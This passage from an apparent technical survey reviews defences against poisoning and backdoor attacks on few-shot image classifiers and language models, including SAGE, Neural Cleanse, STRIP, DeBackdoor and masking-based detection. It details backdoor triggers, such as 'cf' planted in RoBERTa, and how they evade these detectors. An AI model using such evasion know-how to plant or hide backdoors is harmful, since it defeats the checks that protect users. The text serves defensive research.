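The inspectors' results also matter for defences that need a verified set. Zeng and colleagues added poisoned images to the supposedly clean sets of five such defences and measured how well the defences still worked.

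| Defence | What it does | Images in the set | Poisoned images added | Result, clean set → poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | finds poisoned images | 100 | 1 | 99.95% → 3.1% found |
| MNTD | finds backdoored models | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC 0.999 → 0.628 |
| I-BAU | removes a backdoor from a model | 1,000 | 8 | ASR 12.6% → 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | removes a backdoor from a model | 1,000 | 30 | ASR 18.8% → 62.7% |
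| MW-Net | reduces the effect of wrong labels | 100 | 20 | accuracy 91.2% → 81.8% |

Only the I-BAU result, at 0.8% poisoning, supports the claim in the paper's abstract that all five deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the set is poisoned. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, while the figure for Neural Cleanse is for 3% and the one for MW-Net is for 20%. Still, 1% poisoning was enough to make the frequency detector far worse than random guessing.

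I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some of the verified images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model so that it forgets the link between the trigger and the target class. Poisoned images in the verified set teach the model that link again. Fewer poisoned images are needed to defeat I-BAU than Neural Cleanse, and Zeng and colleagues believe this is because I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images.

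These tests used ordinary attacks with wrong labels, most of which an inspector would notice. An attack that keeps the labels correct is more likely to get into the set. If a defender draws 100 images from a source in which 1% are poisoned, the chance that the set contains at least one poisoned image is 63% without inspection. An inspector who catches 14% of the poisoned images lowers that chance only to about 58%. It is unknown whether a correctly labelled poisoned image would do as much harm in the set as a mislabelled one.

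### Finding a clean subset automatically

A defender who instead uses software to choose the most typical images may select poisoned ones, because an attacker can make them look more typical than clean images. Zeng and colleagues tested this kind of selection on Narcissus, a backdoor attack that adds a pattern designed to push images strongly towards the target class. One method chose the 100 images closest to a class centre reconstructed from the trained model. All 100 were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about ten poisoned images. Tan and colleagues' altered images also matched one another better than genuine ones did.

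Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for two parts of the data that teach a model different things. It trains a model on one part, $B$, tests it on the rest of the dataset $D$, and searches for the split that gives the highest loss:

$$B^*=\arg\max_B\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta^*(B),z),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, so searching for a split of the data with this property should separate the two. Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. Zeng and colleagues report that the images it selects are 100% clean under a wide range of attacks.

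The defender can't tell from the loss alone which part is clean, because a model trained only on poisoned images should also do badly on clean ones. Meta-Sift resolves this by assuming that most images are clean and making $B$ the larger part. An attacker who alters most of a support set breaks this assumption.

Meta-Sift suits large datasets better than small ones. It can reject any image that seems doubtful because some defences work with a clean subset smaller than 1% of the data. Being this selective is harder with a 25-image support set, where 1% is less than one image.

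### A vote among verified examples

Defences that use verified sets often need 100 to 10,000 clean images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number to about 20 by also using images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. With only clean examples, a defender has to treat every unusual image as suspicious, but poisoned examples show which kind to look for.

SAGE cleans a large training set before a model learns from it, and the SAGE paper does not test the method on few-shot support sets. SAGE first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset separate from the data under suspicion. Each training step uses 200 labelled reference images, two per class, and predicts the classes of 600 other images from their similarity to the references. Training then adjusts the extractor so that it gives images of the same class more similar features.

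The defender then freezes the extractor and uses the same kind of vote to find poisoned images. Each verified image $x_j$ in the set $G$ has a label $g_j$, which is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of a suspect image $x$ is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the two images' features. SAGE learns the scale $\tau$ together with the extractor, and a larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar references. The defender deletes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

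Suppose a defender has one poisoned reference and three clean ones, and $\tau$ is 10. These similarities are invented.

| Reference | Status | Similarity to the suspect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | poisoned | 0.8 | 2,981 |
| B | clean | 0.5 | 148 |
| C | clean | 0.4 | 55 |
| D | clean | 0.3 | 20 |

The poisoned reference has 2,981 of the 3,204 total weight, so the score is 0.93 and the defender deletes the image. With $\tau=1$, the weights would be nearly equal, the score would be 0.33, and the defender would keep the image.

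The same example shows how much the vote depends on correct verification. Suppose reference B is a poisoned image that the expert has passed as clean, and its similarity to the suspect is also 0.8. A and B then have equal weights but opposite labels, so the score falls to 0.49 and the defender keeps the poisoned suspect because of one verification error. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test verified sets with such errors.

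Their standard set for CIFAR-10 contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Because clean references outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, a suspect must be much more similar to the poisoned ones before SAGE flags it. If its similarity is the same to all the clean references, and the same to both poisoned ones, the gap between the two must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\tau}$$

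The paper's appendix gives two values of $\tau$, about 13 and about 3.5, for what appears to be the same configuration. The required gap is 0.18 with the larger value and 0.66 with the smaller, so anyone who reimplements SAGE needs to know which is right.

### How well the vote worked

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three triggerless attacks of the kind that Peri and colleagues studied. These attacks are fairly similar to hidden-perturbation backdoors. Two of them, Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, alter images so that their features lie close to or around those of the image the attacker wants misclassified. The third, Gradient Matching, alters images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants.

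Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average at every attack strength. Of the 769 to 995 images it removed, 35% to 51% were clean, so it lost at most about 1% of the clean data. After cleaning, Gradient Matching succeeded in at most one of 20 trials, compared with 15 to 20 without a defence, and the other two attacks never succeeded. The cleaned models were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones.

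Other defences found fewer of the poisoned images or deleted much more data. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 on average. Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift to delete the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean, which removed at most 105 poisoned images. Meta-Sift can apparently identify some clean images but not find most of the poisoned ones.

SAGE did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found 126 of Bullseye Polytope's 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success fell from six of 20 trials to two. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack needs most of its poisoned images to work. Few-shot backdoors may need fewer, since FLBA still worked about half the time when it altered only the target class.

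SAGE was also less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which chooses the target-class images that are most useful to poison. Each attack altered 10% of the target class. The table gives ASR and benign accuracy (BA) on CIFAR-10, including for FLARE, which splits the dataset into two clusters using unusual activations from every layer of the network.

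| Attack | No defence, ASR / BA (%) | SAGE, ASR / BA (%) | Activation clustering, ASR / BA (%) | SPECTRE, ASR / BA (%) | FLARE, ASR / BA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 95.2 | 13.1 / 92.8 | 4.3 / 90.2 | 12.4 / 90.5 | 4.5 / 53.6 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 / 94.7 | 27.2 / 94.9 | 89.2 / 94.7 | 89.6 / 94.3 | 7.0 / 55.1 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 / 94.7 | 46.2 / 94.7 | 93.8 / 94.5 | 56.1 / 94.3 | 10.2 / 45.9 |
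| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 / 94.5 | 34.0 / 94.0 | 93.8 / 94.1 | 76.1 / 94.0 | 7.2 / 49.4 |

SAGE offers the best compromise on the three Wicked Oddities attacks, because FLARE achieves a low ASR but loses about half the model's accuracy. However, a backdoor with an ASR of 46% still works. In all four attacks, the poisoned training images contain the trigger itself, so none is a hidden-perturbation backdoor.

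SAGE's success is somewhat surprising because its extractor is trained only to group clean images by class, not to separate poisoned frogs from clean ones. The triggerless attacks may have been easy to detect because all the poisoned images in a trial came from one class and served one goal, which probably gave them similar features. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

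The choice of clean references matters too. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took equal numbers of references from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they picked references at random. The figure of 200 does not quite match the main results, in which SAGE removed about 350 to 500 clean images for the same attacks.

A few-shot user would find it hard to assemble a suitable verified set. For a 5-way task, the standard recipe requires two poisoned images and ten clean ones, and the ten clean images could already serve as a 2-shot support set. SAGE could still help the user decide whether to add more photographs from a doubtful source, but an expert would first have to confirm two poisoned ones, and the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study could rarely recognise poisoned images. Han and colleagues also take their clean references from the suspect dataset,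 which would be impossible if an attacker had altered all 25 support images.

### Training a detector on other photographs

A defender who can guess how an attack works can make poisoned examples instead of finding them. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) does this for prompt learning, a way of adapting CLIP to new classes. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a heron". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with a few trainable vectors, which a user can fit with 2 to 16 labelled images per class. In the federated version, many users, called clients, train these vectors on their own images while CLIP's encoders stay frozen, and a server combines the clients' vectors.

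In the attack, a quarter of the clients add faint noise to some of their images and label them as the target class. They optimise the noise to move an image's CLIP features towards those of the target class's text. Later, adding the noise to a query activates the backdoor. The images look unchanged, but their labels are wrong, so this isn't a clean-label attack.

Khan and colleagues reasoned that noise strong enough to mislead the model must leave a trace in the features. To learn what the trace looks like, they added such noise to photographs from Caltech-101, a public collection of everyday objects. They then trained a small network $D$ to distinguish the features of the noisy images from those of clean ones. The server applies this network to the $n_k$ feature vectors $z_j^k$ that client $k$ sends, and averages the results:

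$$S_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}D(z_j^k)$$

In each round, it ignores the prompt vectors of the $m$ clients with the highest scores, where $m$ is the assumed number of attackers.

With eight images per class, the defence worked well on all five test datasets, even though the detector had seen none of them.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, SABRE-FL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 1.1 |
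| Pets | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 7.6 |
| Food | 20.6 | 1.9 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.5 points. Khan and colleagues write that ASR stayed under 5% on every dataset with 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, but in their main results for eight images it was at least 5% on textures and aircraft. The defence was also weaker with more clients, and ASR on aircraft was 24.7% with 32. When the clients' data differed most, it was 89.6%, higher than the 81.3% with no defence.

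The server must also know roughly how many clients are malicious. When Khan and colleagues deliberately left one attacker in the group, the attack success rate on textures was 11.3%, and when they left four, it was 25.5%.

SABRE-FL requires clients to send the CLIP features of their training images, whereas normally they send only their prompt vectors. Khan and colleagues argue that these features reveal less than the images themselves, because CLIP's frozen encoder was not trained to preserve every detail, but they accept that some private information might leak.

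The server also has to trust that the features are genuine. A malicious client could train its prompt on poisoned images and send the features of clean ones. Khan and colleagues do not describe a check that would catch this, and their attackers did not try it.

A few-shot user who has the support images can avoid that problem by computing the features directly. The detector classifies each image from its features alone, without using its label or the other images, so it needs neither a clean majority in the support set nor verified photographs of herons. Khan and colleagues report that it classified more than 90% of feature vectors correctly on new datasets. If it misclassified 10% of clean images and 10% of altered ones, it would flag two or three images in a clean 25-image set and 22 or 23 in a fully altered one. It would therefore be most useful when every image is poisoned, which is also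 when comparisons within the set are least reliable.

That estimate assumes the defender has trained the detector on the right kind of perturbation. SABRE-FL's detector learned to recognise the trigger noise, whereas FLBA's support images contain different perturbations and no trigger. SABRE-FL's tests varied the datasets and the strength of the noise but always used the same kind of attack. A defender would probably have to generate FLBA-style perturbations on public photographs and train a new detector on them. No published result shows how well that detector would recognise an attacker's perturbations.

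## Can the backdoor be found in the adapted model or when the trigger is used?

A defender who finds nothing wrong with the support set may still catch an attack like FLBA in the adapted model or in a query. The adapted model responds to the trigger, so the defender can search for a small pattern that makes it assign every query to one class. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also add the trigger to a query, where it is a visible patch covering 3.6% of the image. A birdwatcher who looks at each photograph would probably notice the patch, but many systems classify images without anyone looking at them.

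### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known search of the first kind. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a model to label a picture of any other bird "heron" normally takes a large change to the picture, but if the model has a heron backdoor, a small patch is enough.

The defender first picks a class and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to it. A pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image $x$. The search minimises

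$$\ell\big(y_t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the chosen class $y_t$, and the second penalises large patterns. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The defender repeats this for every class, then checks whether one class has an unusually small pattern.

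That check uses the median instead of the mean. If $s_k$ is the size of the pattern for class $k$, the anomaly index is

$$A_k=\frac{|s_k-\mathrm{med}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{med}_j\,|s_j-\mathrm{med}(s)|$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical class's pattern size is from the median size. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The defender flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

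Suppose the birdwatcher's model has a heron backdoor and the search finds these invented pattern sizes, in pixels.

| Class | Pattern size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 20 | 80 | 5.40 |
| Stork | 90 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Egret | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Crane | 104 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Ibis | 112 | 12 | 0.81 |

The median size is 100. The distances from the median, in order, are 0, 4, 10, 12 and 80, so the MAD is 10 and the index for the heron class is 80 / 14.826 = 5.40. The defender flags the heron class and also gets a reconstruction of the trigger.

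Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The search flagged the backdoor's target class every time, but in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people it also flagged 23 classes that the backdoor did not target.

The defender needs the model's gradients and some clean images. Wang and colleagues assume these images are labelled, but the search uses only the target class, so unlabelled images should work too, and a few-shot user can collect those more easily.

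### What an index over five classes can show

The mean-based outlier test can never flag one value among five at a threshold of two standard deviations. The anomaly index avoids that limit because one extreme value hardly affects the median or the MAD. But with five classes, the MAD depends on very few numbers and can be tiny by chance.

Suppose a clean model gives pattern sizes of 80, 98, 100, 103 and 125. The distances from the median are 20, 2, 0, 3 and 25, so the MAD is 3 and the smallest pattern has an index of 4.5. The defender would raise an alarm over a pattern only 20% smaller than the median because three of the other sizes happen to be close together.

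Such false alarms would be common. If the sizes for five clean classes are independent and normally distributed, the smallest has an index above 2 about a quarter of the time. The threshold of 2 suits models with many classes, where the MAD is a stable estimate.

A low index also provides little information. With five classes, the smallest pattern's index is always at least 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, because the MAD cannot exceed that pattern's distance from the median. The MAD is the third-smallest of the five distances, and both the median's distance, which is zero, and the second-smallest pattern's distance are no larger than the smallest pattern's.

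Fewer classes also make large triggers harder to find. Wang and colleagues detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, but only up to 18% in a model that recognizes the ten handwritten digits. With fewer classes, a smaller pattern is enough to make the model assign images to a clean class, so a backdoored class stands out less. They did not test a model with only five classes.

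The index also depends on most classes having no backdoor. In the ten-class digit model, the method could detect backdoors aimed at up to three classes. A trigger that works only on queries from one class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. This takes a lot of computation for 1,283 faces, but a five-class model has only 20 pairs.

### Neural Cleanse and FLBA

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on few-shot classifiers attacked in five ways, using a clean query set for the search. The last column repeats the attack success rate (ASR) from their main Baseline++ tests.

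| Attack | Anomaly index | Above 2? | ASR on Baseline++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 4.64 | yes | 36.2 |
| Blended | 3.04 | yes | 52.3 |
| Refool | 2.25 | yes | 69.8 |
| WaNet | 1.04 | no | 59.7 |
| FLBA | 0.67 | no | 89.1 |

Their text gives BadNet's index as 4.06 instead of 4.64, but either value is well above the threshold.

Neural Cleanse thus gave its highest index to BadNet, the least effective attack, and did not flag FLBA, the most effective. BadNet's high index may partly reflect damage from its wrong labels, or chance. If Liu and colleagues followed the standard procedure, FLBA's index of 0.67 is the lowest possible with five classes, so the smallest pattern did not stand out at all.

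The test is still weak evidence that FLBA evades this kind of search in general. Liu and colleagues report one index for each attack, but not how much it varies between tasks or what the index is for a clean model. If a quarter of clean five-class models exceed the threshold, one value per attack is not enough to tell how often the method catches each attack.

They also don't report the sizes of the patterns, which would help explain the miss. Wang and colleagues could detect a patch covering 18% of the image with ten classes, and FLBA's patch covers far less, so its size is probably not the whole reason. A more likely explanation is that the encoder is sensitive to well-designed patches for any class. Other small patches might move features as far as FLBA's trigger does, but towards the other four classes. All five patterns would then be small, so the target class would not be an outlier.

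### The other defences tested on FLBA

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the adapted model further on clean images. After ten epochs on the original, unaltered support images, ASR was still above 80%. With a new support set from another dataset, ASR dropped sharply after the first epoch but was 77.5% after ten.

Like FLBA, BadNets backdoors can survive this treatment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with BadNets backdoors on clean images for one epoch, and ASR stayed above 93%. The repair described earlier, which adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, brought ASR below 7%. A defender can use this repair only after a search has found a usable trigger.

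For Baseline++, a user with clean support images has a simpler option, which is to discard the final layer, the only part the poisoned images affected, and train a new one on the clean images. If the encoder is clean, as Liu and colleagues assume, the attacker has no influence on the new layer. The fine-tuning result therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to keep the suspect layer.

Changing the images' colours had almost no effect on the attack. Liu and colleagues varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in steps up to a maximum of 0.5. ASR started at 92.7% and never fell below 91.6%, while benign accuracy dropped by at most 1.1 points. The hue results may contain a copying error, because they nearly duplicate those for brightness and their row is also labelled "Brightness".

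These changes were unlikely to disturb the attack, because they treat neighbouring pixels alike and leave the fine pattern of a perturbation largely intact. Tan and colleagues had good results with a median filter and an autoencoder, which combine neighbouring pixels, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing such a filter or any support-set detector.

### Blending a query with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an early method for detecting triggers in use, blends each query with randomly chosen clean images, one at a time, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The model should be unsure about a clean image of a heron blended with a stork and then with an ibis, but it should keep confidently predicting the target class if the query carries a trigger that overrides everything else.

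For $N$ blended copies and $M$ classes, the score is the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for copy $n$. The defender flags queries that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender scores clean queries, fits a normal distribution to the scores and chooses the value that, say, only 1% of clean queries should fall below.

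Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary, but the formula measures how uncertain each copy's prediction is. A model that confidently predicted "stork" for one copy and "ibis" for the next would still get a low score. This could cause false alarms in few-shot classifiers that make very confident predictions.

STRIP's original tests each used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blended copies per image. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images from CIFAR-10 or a traffic-sign dataset. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger, above the abstract's overall figure of less than 1%. With a 90% transparent trigger on CIFAR-10, it still missed only 0.1%. Ten copies were enough for traffic signs and took about six milliseconds.

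STRIP depends on the trigger working on any image. Gao and colleagues also planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2%, but rarely on the other two non-target classes. They concluded that STRIP would probably miss this backdoor unless the defender already had some triggered images to learn from.

FLBA's trigger meets this condition because the attacker designs it to work on queries from every class. In the earlier ProtoNet example, the attack moved the prototype of species A to (0, 1) and that of species B to (4, −1). Suppose blending two images averages their features. Blending a clean query at (1, 0) with an image at (3, 0) gives (2, 0), which is equally far from both prototypes, so the entropy is one bit. Blending a triggered query at (2, 10) with the same image gives (2.5, 5). Its squared distances are 22.25 to A and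 38.25 to B, so the model assigns almost all the probability to A and the entropy is close to zero.

Real encoders do not average features so neatly, and nobody appears to have tested STRIP on FLBA. Blending also fades the patch, which the attacker designed to work at full strength. Nearly every trigger in STRIP's original experiments worked 100% of the time, while FLBA's works on about 60% of ProtoNet queries. If the patch often fails on an intact query, it will presumably fail on many blended copies too, which would raise the entropy and keep STRIP from detecting the trigger.

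Few-shot users would also have to reset the threshold for each new task. The highest possible entropy is 2.32 bits with five classes and 3.32 bits with ten, and a model is less certain when classifying similar species than very different ones. Setting the threshold requires clean queries from that task, though these need no labels.

### Judging each class on its own

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer method for a developer who receives a finished model and a few clean images, and can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. It searches for a trigger that works on nearly all the images. If it finds one for any class, it flags the model as backdoored, without comparing classes with one another.

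The defender first chooses a template, such as a patch, a faint blended pattern or a warp. For a patch, the search starts with a random one and repeatedly changes its colours, shape or position. It keeps changes that make the patch more effective. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that make the patch less effective, but does so less often as the search proceeds. This technique, called simulated annealing, needs no gradients.

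ASR is a poor guide for such a search because a small improvement in the patch often changes no labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

The margin $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and $b$ is the number of clean images, of which 32 were found to be enough. The standard rule flags a model when cASR exceeds 95%, but with the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.6, the formula could give at most about 65%, because the margin cannot exceed 1. Anyone who implements the method would need to resolve this, perhaps by calculating the ordinary ASR of the final trigger.

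The table compares DeBackdoor with the two older methods on patch triggers. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures from an earlier study.

| Dataset | Trigger works on | Neural Cleanse (%) | STRIP (%) | DeBackdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all classes | 90 / 0 | 89 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | all classes | 100 / 0 | 97 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
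| 20 ImageNet classes | all classes | 75 / 0 | 44 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | one class | 7 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 88 / 4 |
| Traffic signs | one class | 21 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 100 / 2 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | one class | 0 / 0 | 10 / 5 | 100 / 0 |

STRIP's result on the ImageNet photographs, the images most like those in few-shot benchmarks, is far below the results in its original paper. Both older methods nearly fail when the trigger works on only one class, as their inventors had warned.

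DeBackdoor looks well suited to few-shot models because its result for a class doesn't depend on the number of other classes. However, none of its tests involved few-shot learning or a hidden-perturbation backdoor, and the 95% threshold could both miss backdoors and raise false alarms. In the main miniImageNet tests, FLBA's ASR was between 60% and 89%, so even the attacker's patch would not reach the threshold. But DeBackdoor's search might find a stronger patch, and on two of the CLIP encoders the attacker's patch worked more than 99% of the time.

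The search can also make the opposite error and flag a clean model, because a clean model may have a patch that works on almost every image. This happened with handwritten digits, where the search could use patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image and in effect draw a new digit. A few-shot model with a sensitive encoder might have the same weakness without any poisoning. Popovic and colleagues regard any trigger with a high ASR as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to use a model, but finding such a trigger does not show whether someone tampered with the support set.

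A defender could measure this risk by adapting the same encoder to many tasks made from public photographs and recording how often the search succeeds on those clean models. The search took about a minute per class on a powerful graphics processor. It ran for 10,000 steps with 32 images per step, so the model had to classify 320,000 images per class. A user can run the search on their own machine, but a hosted service might charge for the queries or block them.

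### Repairing a model without detecting the backdoor

Some defences try to make a model safe without deciding whether it has a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies one for medical versions of CLIP, which users adapt to X-rays or tissue samples by learning a prompt from 32 images per class. The attacker supplies a poisoned prompt as a service provider or through a public repository. The trigger combines faint noise of up to 8/255 with a 24 × 24 patch.

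Their defence, DePLe, assumes that the encoders are clean and that the user has a small, clean, labelled set. It trains a new prompt on that set while pushing it away from the suspect one. With $t_i'$ and $t_i$ as the old and new text for class $i$, and $f_T$ as the text encoder, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\|f_T(t_i')-f_T(t_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the classification error on the clean images and $c$ is the number of classes. Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four ways of altering each query before classifying it. The averages below cover their 12 combinations of model and dataset.

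| Defence | Average ASR (%) | Range of ASR (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 82–100 | 75 |
| Gaussian blur | 72 | 52–91 | 74 |
| JPEG compression | 66 | 45–88 | 69 |
| Feature squeezing | 81 | 52–97 | 74 |
| Pixel deflection | 64 | 32–100 | 47 |
| DePLe | 40 | 5–67 | 77 |

DePLe was the best of the five on average, but a model whose backdoor still works 40% of the time is not safe to use in a hospital. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pushing the new prompt away from the old one. Khan and colleagues report that this push improved clean accuracy, but they don't give the ASR without it. They also give no ASR for a prompt that never had a backdoor, so some of the remaining 40% ASR may come from the trigger's direct effect on the encoder.

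Blurring and compression worked poorly on queries that already contained a trigger, including a patch much too large for mild filtering to erase. We can infer little from this about filtering support images before adaptation, where the filter would have to remove a faint perturbation.

Khan and colleagues also plotted the image features of triggered queries and found that they did not form a single cluster. They suggest that the poisoned prompt contributes to the attack, so the image features need not all move to the target class. A detector that looks for a cluster of strange queries might therefore miss the attack.

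DePLe would not help a victim of FLBA whose only labelled images are the 25 altered ones.

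## How are poisoned examples found when the few examples are text?

A language model can learn to sort film reviews into positive and negative from a few labelled examples. As with images, an attacker may have poisoned either the pretrained model or the examples. The two cases need different defences, and a method that works well against a poisoned model may not help at all against poisoned examples.

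### Hiding words from a backdoored model

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers a user who downloads a language model from a malicious provider. The user has 16 clean reviews of each class and uses them to adapt the model to classify reviews by filling in a blank. A template such as "the movie is ___" follows each review, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. If "great" is more likely than "terrible", the review counts as positive. The trigger is a word or sentence in the review, such as the meaningless word "cf".

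Masking-differential prompting (MDP), a defence, relies on the trigger's unusually strong influence on the model's prediction. Hiding a random word in an ordinary review usually doesn't change the opinion it expresses, but hiding the trigger in a poisoned review can switch the prediction to the other class.

MDP uses the few clean examples as reference points. For each reference $i$, it stores the probabilities $a_i$ that the model gives to all the words that could fill the blank. A new query $x$ produces its own probabilities $p(x)$, and MDP measures how far these are from each reference:

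$$d_i(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,a_i\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. MDP then hides some words and recalculates the distances. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, compares the distances before and after. It is 1 if the references stay in the same order from nearest to farthest, and −1 if the order reverses. MDP repeats this many times with different words hidden, and flags the query if $\tau$ varies by more than a threshold $\gamma$. Xi and colleagues hid a fifth of the words each time, with 50 repetitions.

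Suppose the query is "A dull, lifeless film cf" and there are four references, two positive and two negative. The trigger, "cf", makes the model treat the review as positive, so both positive references are nearer to the query than the negative ones. Suppose also that hiding any of the four ordinary words leaves this order unchanged, so $\tau$ is 1, but hiding "cf" puts both negative references ahead of the positive ones. Hiding "cf" then changes the order of four of the six pairs of references, so $\tau$ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. Over the five choices of hidden word, the standard deviation of $\tau$ is 0.53.

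Now suppose a second review has "overall" in place of "cf", and that hiding "dull" swaps the two negative references while hiding any other word changes nothing. Then $\tau$ is 0.67 once and 1 four times, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the first review and pass the second.

STRIP, the blending test for queries, flags predictions that are too stable, which is the opposite of MDP's rule. The rules differ because STRIP leaves the trigger in place and changes the rest of the input, whereas MDP sometimes removes the trigger.

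### How well masking worked

Xi and colleagues tested MDP on five datasets, four with two classes and one with six. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using five attacks. They also adapted three older defences to the few-shot setting. ONION looks for words that make a sentence much harder for a language model to predict. RAP inserts a specially trained word and measures how much the prediction changes. The third is a text version of STRIP. The table gives the average share of triggered queries that each defence missed across the five datasets, with thresholds chosen to reject about 5% of clean training texts.

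| Attack | Trigger | STRIP (%) | ONION (%) | RAP (%) | MDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | rare words such as "cf" | 80 | 21 | 45 | 5 |
| LWP | rare words | 94 | 17 | 49 | 5 |
| EP | the word "cf" | 82 | 9 | 50 | 6 |
| AddSent | "I watch this 3D movie" | 72 | 31 | 48 | 7 |
| SOS | a sentence with three chosen words | 77 | 55 | 52 | 2 |

MDP wrongly flagged at most 5.4% of clean queries. ONION missed fewer triggered queries than MDP in three of the 25 tests, although Xi and colleagues write that MDP had the lowest miss rate in all of them. ONION's results are also inconsistent. In one test, it missed 4.1% of triggered queries and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean ones. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.91, but Xi and colleagues report 0.65. MDP's advantage over ONION is therefore less certain than its advantage over the other two defenses.

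The reference points account for much of MDP's success. When Xi and colleagues measured only how much the model's confidence in its prediction varied, the average miss rate rose from 5% to 55%. The template also mattered. The main tests used a template of trainable vectors, which the user could adjust so that hiding words had less effect on clean reviews. With a template of ordinary words, MDP missed about a fifth of triggered queries on average and 38% in the worst case.

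Xi and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade MDP, but they proved that evasion has a cost in a simplified case. A text has $n$ words, one of which is the trigger, and the defender hides one word at a time and uses a single reference. The probability of the target class is at least $\kappa^+$ when the trigger is visible and at most $\kappa^-$ when it is hidden. If $h(p)$ is the divergence from the reference when that probability is $p$, an attacker can stay below the threshold only if

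$$|h(\kappa^+)-h(\kappa^-)|\le\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma$$

The limit follows because a score that takes one value $n-1$ times and another value once has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/n$ times the gap between the two values. To avoid detection, the attacker must narrow the gap by using a weaker trigger.

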